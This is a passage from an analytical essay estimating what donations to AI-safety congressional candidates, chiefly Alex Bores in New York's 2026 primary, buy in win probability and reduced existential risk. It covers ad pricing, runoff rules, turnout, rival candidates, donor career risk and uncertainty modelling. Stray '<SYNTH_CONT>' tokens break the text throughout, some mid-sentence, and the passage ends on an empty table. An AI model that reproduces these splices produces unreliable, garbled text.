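| TVNewsCheck, highest premium | 4 times | 25% |

Price alone would therefore justify Neyman's figure of a quarter only in the most extreme cases, but that figure also reflects the signalling value of early donations. His implied figure for a late donation is 50–60%, which is close to the Las Vegas average.

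The premium that super PACs pay over candidates for airtime varies with demand. TVNewsCheck found a super PAC paying $350 for a Las Vegas spot when a candidate paid $175. But in one September week, the Obama and Romney campaigns and a pro-Obama super PAC all paid $475 for a spot on another station's noon news, because airtime was not scarce. Some candidates also give up their discount and pay more so that a higher bidder can't displace their ad.

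The discount also applies to a smaller part of campaign advertising than it used to. The lowest-rate guarantee covers broadcasting, and nearly 30% of political ad spending in the 2026 cycle had gone to streaming by 10 May, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming* (2026). A donor should therefore not apply the television premium to a super PAC's whole budget.

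The rules are in dispute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued guidance extending the discount to political parties and joint fundraising committees, which let candidates and other committees raise money together. Candidates challenged the guidance in the Fourth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, arguing that it diluted their legal right. The court struck it down in August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the Supreme Court left the cheaper rates available, CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Republicans in fight over broadcast ad rates* reported. In October it paused the appeals court's ruling through the midterms, according to Roll Call's *Political ad rates case frozen through midterms* (2026).

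Campaign Legal Center argued in its *Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2026) that the FCC's position would in effect let super PACs get the discount too. If that is right and the guidance survives, a super PAC's dollar will buy nearly as much airtime as a campaign's, so hostile spending will cancel more of each donation's effect. These rulings came too late to affect the June primary in the 12th district.

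### Do other donors fill the gap?

A donation can also change how much the candidate's other supporters give. Research on fundraising suggests that early in a campaign it may attract more money. Later it is more likely to displace other donations, because organisations that support many candidates can move their funds to whichever campaign is short of money.

Suppose that each dollar given to a campaign leads a friendly super PAC to spend 50 cents less on the race, and that a super PAC dollar does 60% as much as a campaign dollar. The race then loses the equivalent of 30 cents of campaign spending, so the gift has 70% of its apparent effect there. The super PAC spends the 50 cents on another race, and how much that is worth to a donor who cares about AI safety depends on whether the candidate it supports there also cares about AI safety.

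*Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) found that when one of a candidate's top donors dies, the candidate becomes less likely to win later elections. This suggests that other supporters do not fully replace what a major donor provided. The timing of a death has little to do with the candidate's popularity, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that donors favour likely winners.

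But a top donor may also provide introductions, advice or fundraising help that doesn't appear in public records. A donor's death removes these along with the donations, so we can't tell from the study how much of a $3,500 cheque other donors would have replaced. In the Bores race, the contribution limit made direct replacement harder because supporters who had already given the maximum couldn't give more to the campaign.

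### When the primary does not settle the seat

In New York's 12th district, the model needed only the primary margin. Elsewhere, a donor may need to use a different margin or add another stage to the calculation.

In a toss-up district, a gift that helps a candidate win the primary puts them in Congress only if they also win in November. If the gift raises their chance of nomination by 0.02 percentage points and they would have a 50% chance in November as the nominee, it raises their chance of winning the seat by 0.01 points. For a donor who also cares which party wins, it also matters whether the primary rival would have been a stronger nominee.

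The basic formula can also be applied to general election donations, but with different inputs. Suppose that 350,000 people vote in an evenly matched race and the forecast margin has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One more net vote then has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of changing the result, slightly higher than in Neyman's October forecast for Bores. But if a net vote costs $2,500, as one commenter guessed for such races, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point costs about $1.1 million, nearly six times Neyman's $190,000 for advertising alone.

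Other donors are also more likely to fill a funding gap in a toss-up race, because the national parties concentrate on such seats. The parties gained more freedom to do so on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what they could spend in coordination with their candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026).

Some states, including Texas and Georgia, hold a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority in the primary. For a candidate competing for second place, the margin that matters in the first round is the gap between second and third. Suppose that one net vote has a 1 in 30,000 chance of deciding who finishes second, and that the candidate would have a 35% chance in the runoff. A gift that gains 12 votes then raises the chance of nomination by

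12 × 1/30,000 × 0.35 = 0.014 percentage points.

When a race can go to a runoff, a donation to a trailing candidate can help even if the gap to the leader is too large to close. The leader needs more than half of all votes cast to avoid the runoff. Persuading a supporter of any rival, even a minor one, moves the leader one vote closer to a majority, while bringing out a new supporter moves the leader only half a vote closer because it also adds to the votes cast. Winning a majority raises the leader's chance of taking the seat only by the chance that they would have lost the runoff. The runoff also has its own contribution limit, so the same donor can give again.

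California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot, and the top two go on to November. In the 2024 primary for its 16th district, Sam Liccardo finished first, about 8,000 votes ahead of Evan Low and Joe Simitian, who tied for second with 30,249 votes each. Under California's rules, the tie would have put all three on the November ballot, but a recount gave Low second place by five votes. A few more votes would have decided who went on to November, despite the large gap between first and second.

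Low reached the November election, but Liccardo beat him comfortably. A donor therefore has to multiply the chance of changing who finishes second in the primary by that candidate's chance of winning in November. In a safe Democratic district, a Democrat's chance of winning in November depends on who else advances. A Democrat facing a Republican is almost certain to win, so the primary effectively settles the seat, but if two Democrats advance, the November election decides it.

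| Election rules | Margin that matters in the primary | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes win, safe seat | candidate against strongest rival | about 1 |
| Most votes win, toss-up seat | candidate against strongest rival | chance of winning in November |
| Runoff, candidate near second place | second place against third | chance of winning the runoff, then November |
| Top two, safe seat, other place goes to the weaker party | candidate against next candidate of the same party | about 1 |
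| Top two, safe seat, other place goes to the same party | second place against third | chance of winning in November |

The rules also affect when a donor should give. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* recommended $3,500 for Bores, whose general election would not be competitive. It recommended $7,000 for Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has sponsored AI safety bills, because under the top-two system he could face another Democrat in November and would then need money for that contest as well.

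### When turnout is uncertain

If the cost of a vote and the uncertainty about vote shares stay the same, a donor who overestimates turnout by 20% will also overestimate the cost per percentage point by 20%.

A donor who is unsure about turnout should average 1/N over the possible turnouts, where N is the number of voters, instead of using the average turnout. For example, if turnout is equally likely to be 60,000 or 120,000, the average is 90,000. But each vote is twice as likely to be decisive in the smaller electorate, and averaging the two probabilities gives the same answer as a turnout of 80,000. That would lower Neyman's $190,000 to about $170,000.

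Averaging 1/N, where N is the number of voters, gives a lot of weight to very small electorates. The district's five primaries from 2016 to 2024 had an average of about 66,000 voters, but averaging 1/N gives the same result as if each had only 44,000. The 2016 primary, with 17,000 voters, accounts for half of the 1/N total. A primary for an open seat with several well-known candidates was unlikely to draw so few voters, so a forecaster would have good reason to give 2016 much less weight.

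An error in the turnout estimate matters less if the number of votes the campaign gains rises with turnout. A television advertisement reaches the same viewers whether or not they vote. If twice as many of them vote, it may win twice as many votes, which would offset the lower chance that each vote is decisive. In Neyman's model, $300,000 buys 1,000 net votes, or 1.1 percentage points of the total. If it bought 1.1 points at any turnout, it would raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points whether 45,000 or 90,000 people voted.

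Canvassing is different because a volunteer can have only so many conversations in an hour. If each conversation is with a likely voter, the number of votes gained hardly depends on how many other people turn out, so the error has its full effect. Mail is in between, because campaigns can send it to people who usually vote, but some of them will stay at home when turnout is low. A donor funding a mixture of these activities can expect the cost per percentage point to rise with turnout, but less than proportionally.

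Turnout can also affect who is ahead. If 20,000 extra people vote and prefer the strongest rival by 60% to 40%, the candidate's margin falls by 4,000 votes. A donor can allow for this by simulating turnout and vote shares together, so that the shares depend on who votes. The simulation should also reflect that competitive races tend to draw more voters. Otherwise it will produce too many near-ties in tiny electorates, where each vote counts most, and overstate the gift's effectiveness.

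## What is a win worth for AI risk?

The vote-margin model estimates only the chance of winning, so a donor has to put a value on the win separately. In October 2025, Neyman estimated that electing Bores would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 5,000, or two basis points.

### From one seat to two basis points

Neyman multiplied four guesses:

| Step | Neyman's figure | Reduction in risk so far |
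|---|---|---|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US decisions on AI | 5 percentage points | 500 basis points |
| Congress's share of the government's influence | 10% | 50 basis points |
| Improvement in Congress from having Bores there | 2% | 1 basis point |
| Doubling for what Bores might do outside Congress | 2 | 2 basis points |

If a thoroughly unwise Congress scores 0 and a thoroughly wise one scores 100, the 2% means that Bores would raise the score by two points, say from 40 to 42. The chain assumes that a two-point rise reduces the risk equally wherever Congress starts.

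At Neyman's launch-day price of $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, 100 points would cost $8.5 million. This figure is useful for scaling, though nobody could buy a certain win at that rate. Dividing it by two basis points gives $4.25 million per basis point of existential risk. The same calculation gives $5.25 million for donations later in 2025 and $15–17.5 million by April 2026, when donations did less to raise the chance of winning.

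A $3,500 gift on launch day would therefore reduce existential risk by about 1 in 12 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the gift would save more than 600 lives in expectation, at about $5 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life through its top charities costs several thousand dollars. This is why Neyman thought the gift compared well with giving to causes outside AI, even without counting future generations.

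One commenter on Neyman's post compared his result with two benchmarks for spending on existential risk: $100 million per basis point of risk reduced, as the threshold for a good bet, and $3.5 billion per basis point, as a rough figure for what society should be willing to pay. A launch-day gift is more than 20 times as cost-effective as the first benchmark and about 800 times as cost-effective as the second. Someone choosing between charities should use the $100 million benchmark, because the money could otherwise go to another project that meets it.

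In December 2025, Neyman wrote that a donation to Bores that month did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. For donors who care only about preventing AI from taking over, he guessed the figure was 10 times.

The gap between 25 and 10 comes from Neyman's view of the future. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%, so the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. Raising the first probability by one percentage point adds 0.20 points to that 15%, while raising the second by one point adds 0.75. Neyman thought that competent, honest politicians would matter a great deal for the second probability. A donor who thinks a takeover is 90% likely should give more weight to the first, because a point on the second then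 adds only 0.10, compared with 0.20 for a point on the first.

Neyman did not show how he reached the multiple of 25. If a December gift cost $5.25 million per basis point, the multiple implies that the charity pays about $130 million per basis point, which is close to the commenter's bar of $100 million. But both figures rest on the judgement of people who share many views about AI.

### How much can one member do?

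The first guess, that US policy could change the total risk by five points, depends on how dangerous the donor thinks AI is. Neyman puts the chance of a takeover alone at 25%, so a change of that size is possible. Someone who thinks the total risk is 1% however the government behaves has to use a much smaller number. The 10% for Congress reflects Neyman's view that the executive branch matters more. It could be too low, since only Congress can pass a statute that overrides the states' AI laws.

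Neyman's boldest guess is that Bores would have 2% of Congress's influence. An equal share for each of the 535 voting members would be about 0.19%, less than a tenth of that. Neyman argued that few members knew or cared much about AI safety, so colleagues would listen to one who did. He thought Bores could use this position to get money for AI safety into a spending bill, improve other members' AI bills, or sponsor a major safety law once that was politically possible.

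Neyman estimated the value of the first route. The federal budget is about $7 trillion, and he thought a determined member could plausibly add a line worth $1 billion. Allowing for the chance of failure, he expected about $50 million a year in extra government funding for research on existential risk from AI, or $100 million over a two-year term. That is about $12 for every dollar of the notional $8.5 million. He expected the government's grants to be worse than those of existing funders. If they were a tenth as good, the $100 million would be worth $10 million, only slightly more than the cost. So this route alone could justify a launch-day gift, but not one at April's prices.

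Research on Congress suggests that new members usually achieve little through their own bills. Political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman score House members on how many bills they introduce and how far each bill gets, giving more weight to substantial ones. Committee chairs, senior members and majority-party members tend to score highest. By another count, only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the 2019–20 Congress were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Amendments are also hard for a newcomer to use, because the majority's leaders control the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments to most major bills reach the House floor.

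These measures miss informal influence, such as advising colleagues or getting a paragraph into another member's bill. A well-known attempt to predict such influence gives reason for caution. In 2022 donors from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, backed the researcher Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Some argued that Flynn might get Congress to fund President Biden's $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, because nobody strongly opposed it and no member had made it a priority. A critic replied that Democrats already held the House and had funded almost none of the plan. The likeliest obstacle was the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills that lack 60 votes, and a House member has no influence over that. Flynn lost the primary, so the prediction was never tested.

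Blocking a bill can be easier than passing one. In mid-2025 the Senate considered a moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, then backed out within a day, and the moratorium failed, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so many colleagues were ready to follow her. As one of 100 senators in a closely divided chamber, Blackburn also had more leverage than a new House member would.

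Bores had a better record than most newcomers. According to Neyman, he passed more bills in his first year in the State Assembly than any other first-year legislator, and more in his second than any other second-year legislator. He also persuaded the Assembly's leaders to hold a vote on the RAISE Act while technology companies were lobbying hard against it. But the bill also needed the governor's signature, and the governor later rewrote it, which shows the limits of his skill as a legislator.

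Neyman's argument also relied on Bores being unusual. He wrote that Bores might be the only member of Congress who prioritized AI safety and had any expertise in it. That became less plausible within a year. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer were leading a bipartisan push for House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act (CBS News, *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, won a House seat in November.

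Having more committed members in Congress could raise or lower the value of electing another. Allies make a bill easier to pass, but the sixth specialist in a subject adds less than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the total improvement in Congress grows with the square root of the number of committed members, and that the first adds 2%. The sixth would then add about 0.4%, and the value of a win would fall from two basis points to 0.4. Expertise in catastrophic risks is still much rarer than interest in AI, so the true discount is probably smaller.

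### What would Lasher have done with the seat?

Neyman's chain gives the value of having Bores in Congress but doesn't subtract the value of what his rival would have done there. In a close race, that rival would most likely have been Micah Lasher, who won.

Lasher supported AI regulation. LegiPlex's *Micah Lasher Authored & Sponsored Legislation* lists him as a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. He also supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reports that, after winning, he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

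On some AI questions, Lasher favoured more regulation than Bores, "the AI candidate". Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* lists bills of Lasher's that Bores voted against, often as the only Democrat. They would have restricted the use of AI in hiring and bank lending, protected health data, and required a study of AI's effects on jobs. Bores mostly objected that they were too broad. The article is a partisan account, since its author had hosted a fundraiser for Lasher, and the bills have little to do with existential risk.

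Bores and Micah Lasher differed most clearly in their priorities. Bores published a plan for AI policy in February 2026 and made it central to his campaign, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Lasher campaign's *Platform and Policies* covered housing, health care, immigration, climate, foreign policy and much else, but had no section on AI. Lasher would probably have voted the same way as Bores on a safety bill, but he was less likely to spend months writing one.

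The table shows how much this matters. The April column uses $325,000 per percentage point, the middle of the range for that month.

| Share of Bores's value that Lasher would also provide | Net reduction in risk | Cost per basis point, launch day | Cost per basis point, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 basis points | $4.25 million | $16 million |
| 25% | 1.5 | $5.7 million | $22 million |
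| 50% | 1 | $8.5 million | $33 million |
| 75% | 0.5 | $17 million | $65 million |
| 90% | 0.2 | $43 million | $163 million |

Since most of Neyman's 2% came from effort and expertise rather than votes, a discount of a quarter to a half seems reasonable. The gift would still meet the $100 million threshold if the other steps in the estimate are right. A donor backing a safety champion against a rival who opposes regulation would apply no discount, and might even raise the estimate.

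### Later offices and short timelines

Neyman doubled his estimate because he thought roughly half of Bores's impact might come from outside Congress, especially from a cabinet post. He gave Bores, if elected, a 4% chance of eventually becoming a senator, a 4% chance of getting a cabinet-level post, a 2% chance of becoming governor and a 0.2% chance of becoming president.

Leaving out the Senate, which is part of Congress, these add up to about 6%. For that 6% to match the House seat's one basis point, the other offices have to be worth an average of about 16 basis points each. In Neyman's chain, the government outside Congress accounts for 450 basis points, so the doubling requires Bores to make that part of the government 3.6% wiser if he gets one of these jobs. That is believable for a secretary of commerce who knows the subject well, but less so for a governor.

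These jobs would come years later, and the important decisions about AI may come first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the former White House adviser Dean Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. Suppose the chance is 85%, spread evenly over the 20 years, and that an official can do nothing useful after superintelligence arrives. An office that Bores reached after six years would then keep about 75% of its value, so Neyman's factor of 2 would become 1.75. After ten years, it would be about 1.6. Many people expect superintelligence much sooner than an even spread implies, and if they are right, the factor would be closer to 1.

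Timelines can therefore at most halve the estimate through this factor. They also affect the value of the House seat itself. If the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, whoever is in Congress then matters more, but a new member has no time to gain seniority or a good committee post.

### What the Democratic victory changes

Bores would have entered a Congress in which his party controlled both houses. According to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), the new majority can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees. Members of the majority also have a better chance of passing their own bills. These advantages make a majority seat more useful to someone with a specialised agenda.

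In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argued that a strong AI law had become much more likely. With 56 Democratic senators, a bill would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte.

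*How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that President Trump can still veto bills. An override takes two thirds of each house, so if Democrats have 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, they would need the votes of 29 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill because AI companies were softening their opposition and a midterm defeat might lead him to replace his advisers.

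One more supporter of a law matters most when the result could go either way, just as one more vote does in an election, so supporters don't necessarily become more valuable as the law becomes more likely to pass. If House Democrats would pass a safety bill without Bores, he could improve its contents but not claim credit for the whole law. A large majority also weakens a single member's bargaining position. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa 2026) reports that House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. With about 260 Democrats in the House, the party's leaders can lose about 40 of them and still have the 218 votes needed to pass a bill. If there had been only 220, three determined members could have stopped a bill and demanded changes.

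The value of a win also depends on timing. A member who takes office in January has little chance to shape a bill that passes in the spring, because much of the work on it will have happened before January. A win is probably worth more if the member already has allies and a draft bill ready than if the member is a newcomer who needs a few years to build influence.

### Could a win make things worse?

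All the estimates so far assume that electing Bores would reduce AI risk, but Dickens was not sure. In a comment on Neyman's post, he pointed to statements in which Bores seemed to favour racing to build AI, praised New York's funding of an AI research lab and called safety the pro-innovation position.

Dickens thinks the best hope of survival is for governments to ban the development of the most advanced AI until someone knows how to make it safe. He guesses that the average Democrat would go along with a ban if the political mood shifted. He worries that a member with firm pro-innovation views might resist it, and that colleagues might defer to that member as an expert. In that case, the qualities that make Bores valuable in Neyman's estimate would make him harmful. But Dickens also notes that politicians face pressure to express pro-innovation views, and that Bores might still support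 a pause.

One reply was that innovation and profit are different. Companies racing each other may each take risks that could wreck the whole industry, as Chernobyl set back nuclear power, so a regulator who wants innovation has good reason to restrain them. This is a defense of Bores's slogan, but we can't infer from it how he would vote on a ban.

Suppose that Bores makes Congress 2% better in most futures, but that if a ban becomes a real possibility, he opposes it and makes Congress 10% worse. His expected effect is negative if the chance of that happening is more than one in six. A ban looks less remote now than it did in 2025. After the midterms, a Democratic congresswoman called for a ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause in advanced development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.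 Lasher's support for a data-centre moratorium also suggests that he might have been at least as open to a halt as Bores. Still, several things would have to go wrong together for Bores to do harm, and a member who takes the danger seriously could change his mind as the evidence changes. The expected effect is probably still positive, though smaller than Neyman's figure.

The critic of Flynn's campaign also argued more broadly against effective altruists seeking elected office as a movement. Nearly all of them live in places where only Democrats win, so their candidates would become a faction of one party. Republicans would then have less reason to work with them, although most lasting laws need support from both parties, and opponents would have a reason to attack the movement's ideas. The critic preferred influencing politicians already in office, on questions where neither party had taken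 a side and few people would object.

By 2026 that last condition no longer held for AI. Leading the Future had entered politics with more than $100 million to fight regulation, so staying out of elections would not have kept AI from getting political attention. But the history partly supports the critic. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's involvement in AI legislation. On this account, the safety side helped create the opposition, though by lobbying for bills rather than running candidates.

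Donors have tried to avoid becoming a faction by supporting both parties. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) reports that in the November elections the Democrats backed by the Anthropic-funded Public First network won, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. One wave election is weak evidence about a long-term strategy, and bills such as the Stop Rogue AI Act still have sponsors from both parties. The critic also did not object to individuals running for office or to people helping campaigns. Bores, a sitting legislator with union ties and many other interests, fit that exception better than Flynn had.

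### Making an example of a candidate

A congressional race can also affect what other politicians do, and Neyman thought Leading the Future attacked Bores for that purpose. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he traced the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that opposed Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. Porter lost, and Neyman believes her defeat frightened Congress out of regulating cryptocurrency.

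Neyman's contacts in Washington told him that the strategy was working and that members of Congress were hearing advice to avoid pro-safety positions. Bores wrote in an op-ed, which Gizmodo covered, that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI. Both accounts come from people on the same side, but the reaction they describe is plausible.

If politicians draw a lesson from who wins, a victory is worth more than the seat:

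value of the gift = change in the chance of winning × (value of the seat + value of the lesson).

The value of the lesson is the difference between how other politicians would behave after a win and after a loss. If a Bores victory would have led 20 other members each to do a twentieth as much for AI safety as Bores would, the lesson would have been worth as much as his own work in Congress. Neyman thought it would be unreasonable for politicians to conclude much from a narrow result, but he expected them to react very differently to a win by 1% and a loss by 1%. That expected reaction was one of his three reasons for valuing a win more highly in April than in October. The others were that the attacks had made Bores better known, which improved his chances of higher office, and that House Democrats would now see him as a leader on AI. Neyman did not publish a new figure for the value of a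 win.

Bores's loss was a partial test, and observers disagreed about what it meant. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* described it as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Axios concluded that it did not show future candidates would shy away from AI safety. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash had brought him close to winning. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* said it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt him.

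Politicians did not seem very frightened. Six days after the primary, *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* (Janssen, 2026) reported on a new plan from Abdul El-Sayed. In November, Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, by Gage's count, and Hashim expected members of Congress to fear it less. The Democratic wave makes it hard to tell how much any super PAC contributed to these results. But if the fear faded within five months of a loss, a win in June would have reduced it less than Neyman expected.

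Candidates may also have learned something from the support that Bores received. Rogelberg quotes Kovacevich's view that pro-safety groups were promising to support politicians who lead on regulation, while Leading the Future was promising to punish them. Donations can make the promise of support more believable even if the candidate loses. The vote-margin model leaves this benefit out, and nobody has measured it.

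### What the gift costs the donor

Donations to federal candidates are public, and Neyman warned that they could hurt donors' chances of working in the federal government. He believed the Trump administration was already applying political tests for some positions. He also thought giving to Democrats might have a 1–2% chance of preventing a permanent resident from becoming a citizen.

Neyman weighed the career risk using two quantities: p, the chance that the donor will want a federal job, and r, the good the donor would do in that job as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. He put the chance of an administration that discriminates against past donors at 50%. Under such an administration, he put the chance that someone would be denied the job because of a donation at 20% for technical researchers and 40% for governance researchers. For a technical researcher, the expected loss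 is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × p × r, or 10% of p × r.

For the benefit, he assumed that donating $7,000 on launch day would add about 0.07 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning. He multiplied this by three because a donor willing to give will also meet similar opportunities later. The benefit is then about 0.2% of a Bores victory, and the gift is worthwhile if 10% of p × r is less than that. The last row of the table applies the same method to his April estimate.

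| Gift | Technical researcher should give if p × r is below | Governance researcher should give if p × r is below |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 on launch day | 2% | 1% |
| $3,500 in April 2026 | 0.3% | 0.15% |

Neyman guessed that p was 5–10% and r was 1–3% for a typical technical researcher, so p × r was at most 0.3%. That was far below the limit on launch day, but by April it could reach the limit, making the decision close. Someone with a 50% chance of seeking a government job and an r of 3% has a p × r of 1.5%, and should have given on launch day only if the job was technical.

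The harm to a donor's career hardly depends on the size of the gift, so small donations are the worst choice for someone with no political donations on record. Neyman advised people in AI safety either to give a lot or not to give, unless they already had recent donations to Democrats on file. One commenter thought the worry was overblown because nobody looks up other people's donations. Another replied that federal hiring is different, which seems right at least for political appointments. People who want to keep their donations off the record can give to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, which need not disclose its donors, but by one informal estimate this supports a candidate less than a fifth as effectively as a direct gift.

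The $8.5 million could instead fund training programmes that create about ten additional careers in AI governance, based on Neyman's guess of $500,000 to $1 million per career. He thought ten such careers would do substantially less good than Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. He rated technical safety research lower still because wealthy funders had already paid for the best projects. The next-best political option, in his view, was building relationships with current members of Congress, which he valued at a third to a half as much as giving to Bores. Flynn's critic recommended something similar, so the two disagreed mainly about which option came first.

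Tax narrows the gap between campaigns and charities because political donations are not deductible. A donor who itemises deductions and pays a 35% marginal rate could give a charity almost $5,400 for the same after-tax cost as $3,500 to a campaign, which would reduce Neyman's 25-fold advantage for campaign donations to about 16-fold. For a donor who cares only about AI takeover, and who also thinks Lasher would have provided half of what Bores offered, the advantage would fall from 10-fold to about 3-fold. By April, the higher price of a percentage point would have eliminated that remaining advantage, unless the value of a win had risen as much as Neyman believed.

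## How uncertain is the final figure?

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman (2025) gave a best guess and also estimated about a 50% chance that the true cost per percentage point on launch day was between $40,000 and $170,000. He did not explain how he got this range from his inputs, most of which were single numbers. Dickens rebuilt the model with ranges for most of the inputs and got a middle-50% range of $36,000 to $380,000.

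### Dickens's replication

Dickens calculated the estimate in Squiggle, a programming language in which a variable can stand for a range of values. The program draws a random value for each input, calculates the answer, and repeats this many times. The middle-50% range covers the middle half of the answers.

| Input | Neyman's figure | Dickens's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per net vote | $300 | range spanning a factor of ten |
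| Number of voters | 90,000 | narrow range |
| Winner's lead | 0 to 30 points, all equally likely | accepted |
| Chance that Bores is in the top two | 2/3 | narrow range |
| Chance that he is the loser of the two | 1/2 | narrow range |
| Discount for provoked opposition | 10% | range centred on 10% |
| Multiplier for early money | 2 | 1.33 to 3 |

Dickens's multiplier is for gifts made after launch day, so his result is best compared with Neyman's range for those gifts, which Dickens inferred to be $49,000 to $210,000. The middle of that range is about $101,000, and the middle of Dickens's is about $117,000. Their best guesses are therefore close, but they disagree about how uncertain the figure is.

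Dickens considered the cost per vote by far the most important input, followed by the discount and the multiplier, which he did not rank against each other. He called these two "completely made up", but doubted that either was uncertain by as much as a factor of ten. He had spent 15 minutes looking for research on the cost of a vote and thought another five to ten hours would let him give a figure with more confidence. That may be optimistic, since estimates in the published studies span a wider range than his.

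### How errors multiply

The model multiplies and divides its inputs, so their errors can compound. If four inputs are each off by a factor of two, and all four errors push the answer in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 16. Independent errors would partly cancel, typically leaving the answer off by about a factor of four.

There is a simple rule for combining ranges if each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal cost is as likely to be more than double its middle value as less than half of it. Let S be the top of a middle-50% range divided by the bottom. For independent inputs,

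(ln S)² = (ln S₁)² + (ln S₂)² + …

Dickens's ranges for the cost per vote and the multiplier have an S of 10 and about 2.3, respectively. Combined, they give an S of 11.5, close to the 10.6 that his program produced. Nearly all of the uncertainty in his final figure therefore comes from the cost per vote.

By the same rule, Neyman's range seems slightly too narrow. He allowed for a factor of two either way on the $300. If that is a middle-50% range, its S is 4. The S of his final range is only 4.25, which adds very little for error in the multiplier, the discount and the forecast of the race.

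The next table changes one input at a time, starting from Neyman's $105,000 for a gift later in 2025. It centres Dickens's factor of ten on $300 and uses his range for the multiplier. Turnout ranges from its 2018 level to a third more than Neyman expected. The discount for a hostile reaction ranges from zero to half of each gift. The last row replaces Neyman's view of the race with the three forecasting models.

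| Input | Values tried | Cost per percentage point | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per net vote | $95 to $950 | $33,000 to $332,000 | 10 |
| Turnout | 45,000 to 120,000 | $53,000 to $140,000 | 2.7 |
| Multiplier for early money | 3 to 1.33 | $70,000 to $158,000 | 2.3 |
| Discount for provoked opposition | 0% to 50% | $95,000 to $189,000 | 2 |
| Decisive-vote probability | 1 in 49,000 to 1 in 81,000 | $83,000 to $137,000 | 1.7 |

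The cost of a vote adds by far the most uncertainty, but the order of the other inputs depends on the ranges chosen for them. Turnout ranks second only because its range in the table includes a return to the 2018 level. A percentage point would cost about $1.6 million if every input took its least favourable value, and about $8,000 if every input took its most favourable. Either combination is very unlikely unless the errors share a cause, such as an author who is too hopeful about campaigning in general.

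### Average cost and average effect

To estimate the expected effect of a gift, a donor should average the votes gained per dollar, not divide the gift by the average cost of a vote. If a vote is equally likely to cost $100 or $900, a $3,500 gift will buy either 35 votes or about 4, which averages about 19. Dividing the gift by the average cost of $500 gives only 7.

The gap grows quickly as the range widens. If the cost of a vote is lognormal, the expected number of votes is the number at the median cost multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the cost. If the middle 50% of the distribution spans a factor of ten, σ is ln 10 ÷ 1.35, or 1.71, and the multiplier is 4.3. At a median cost of $300 per vote, a $3,500 gift would then gain 50 votes on average instead of 12. With Neyman's narrower range of a factor of two either way, the multiplier is 1.7.

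Raising the estimate fourfold on these grounds would be a mistake. Half of the 50 expected votes come from a 4% chance that a vote costs less than $16. At $16 per vote, $1 million would gain more than 60,000 votes in a primary where Neyman expected 90,000 people to vote. A commenter on *Gears for political races* who had canvassed for more than 40 hours was 90% confident that an hour of canvassing gained between 0.1 and 0.8 votes. At $30 an hour, even 0.8 votes an hour works out to $38 per vote, and it is hard to believe that one more advertisement in a crowded race would be twice as cost-effective.

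The next table shows how the expected number of votes falls if the donor rules out the lowest costs and keeps the rest of the curve.

| Lowest cost per vote considered possible | Expected votes from $3,500 | Compared with a certain cost of $300 |
|---|---|---|
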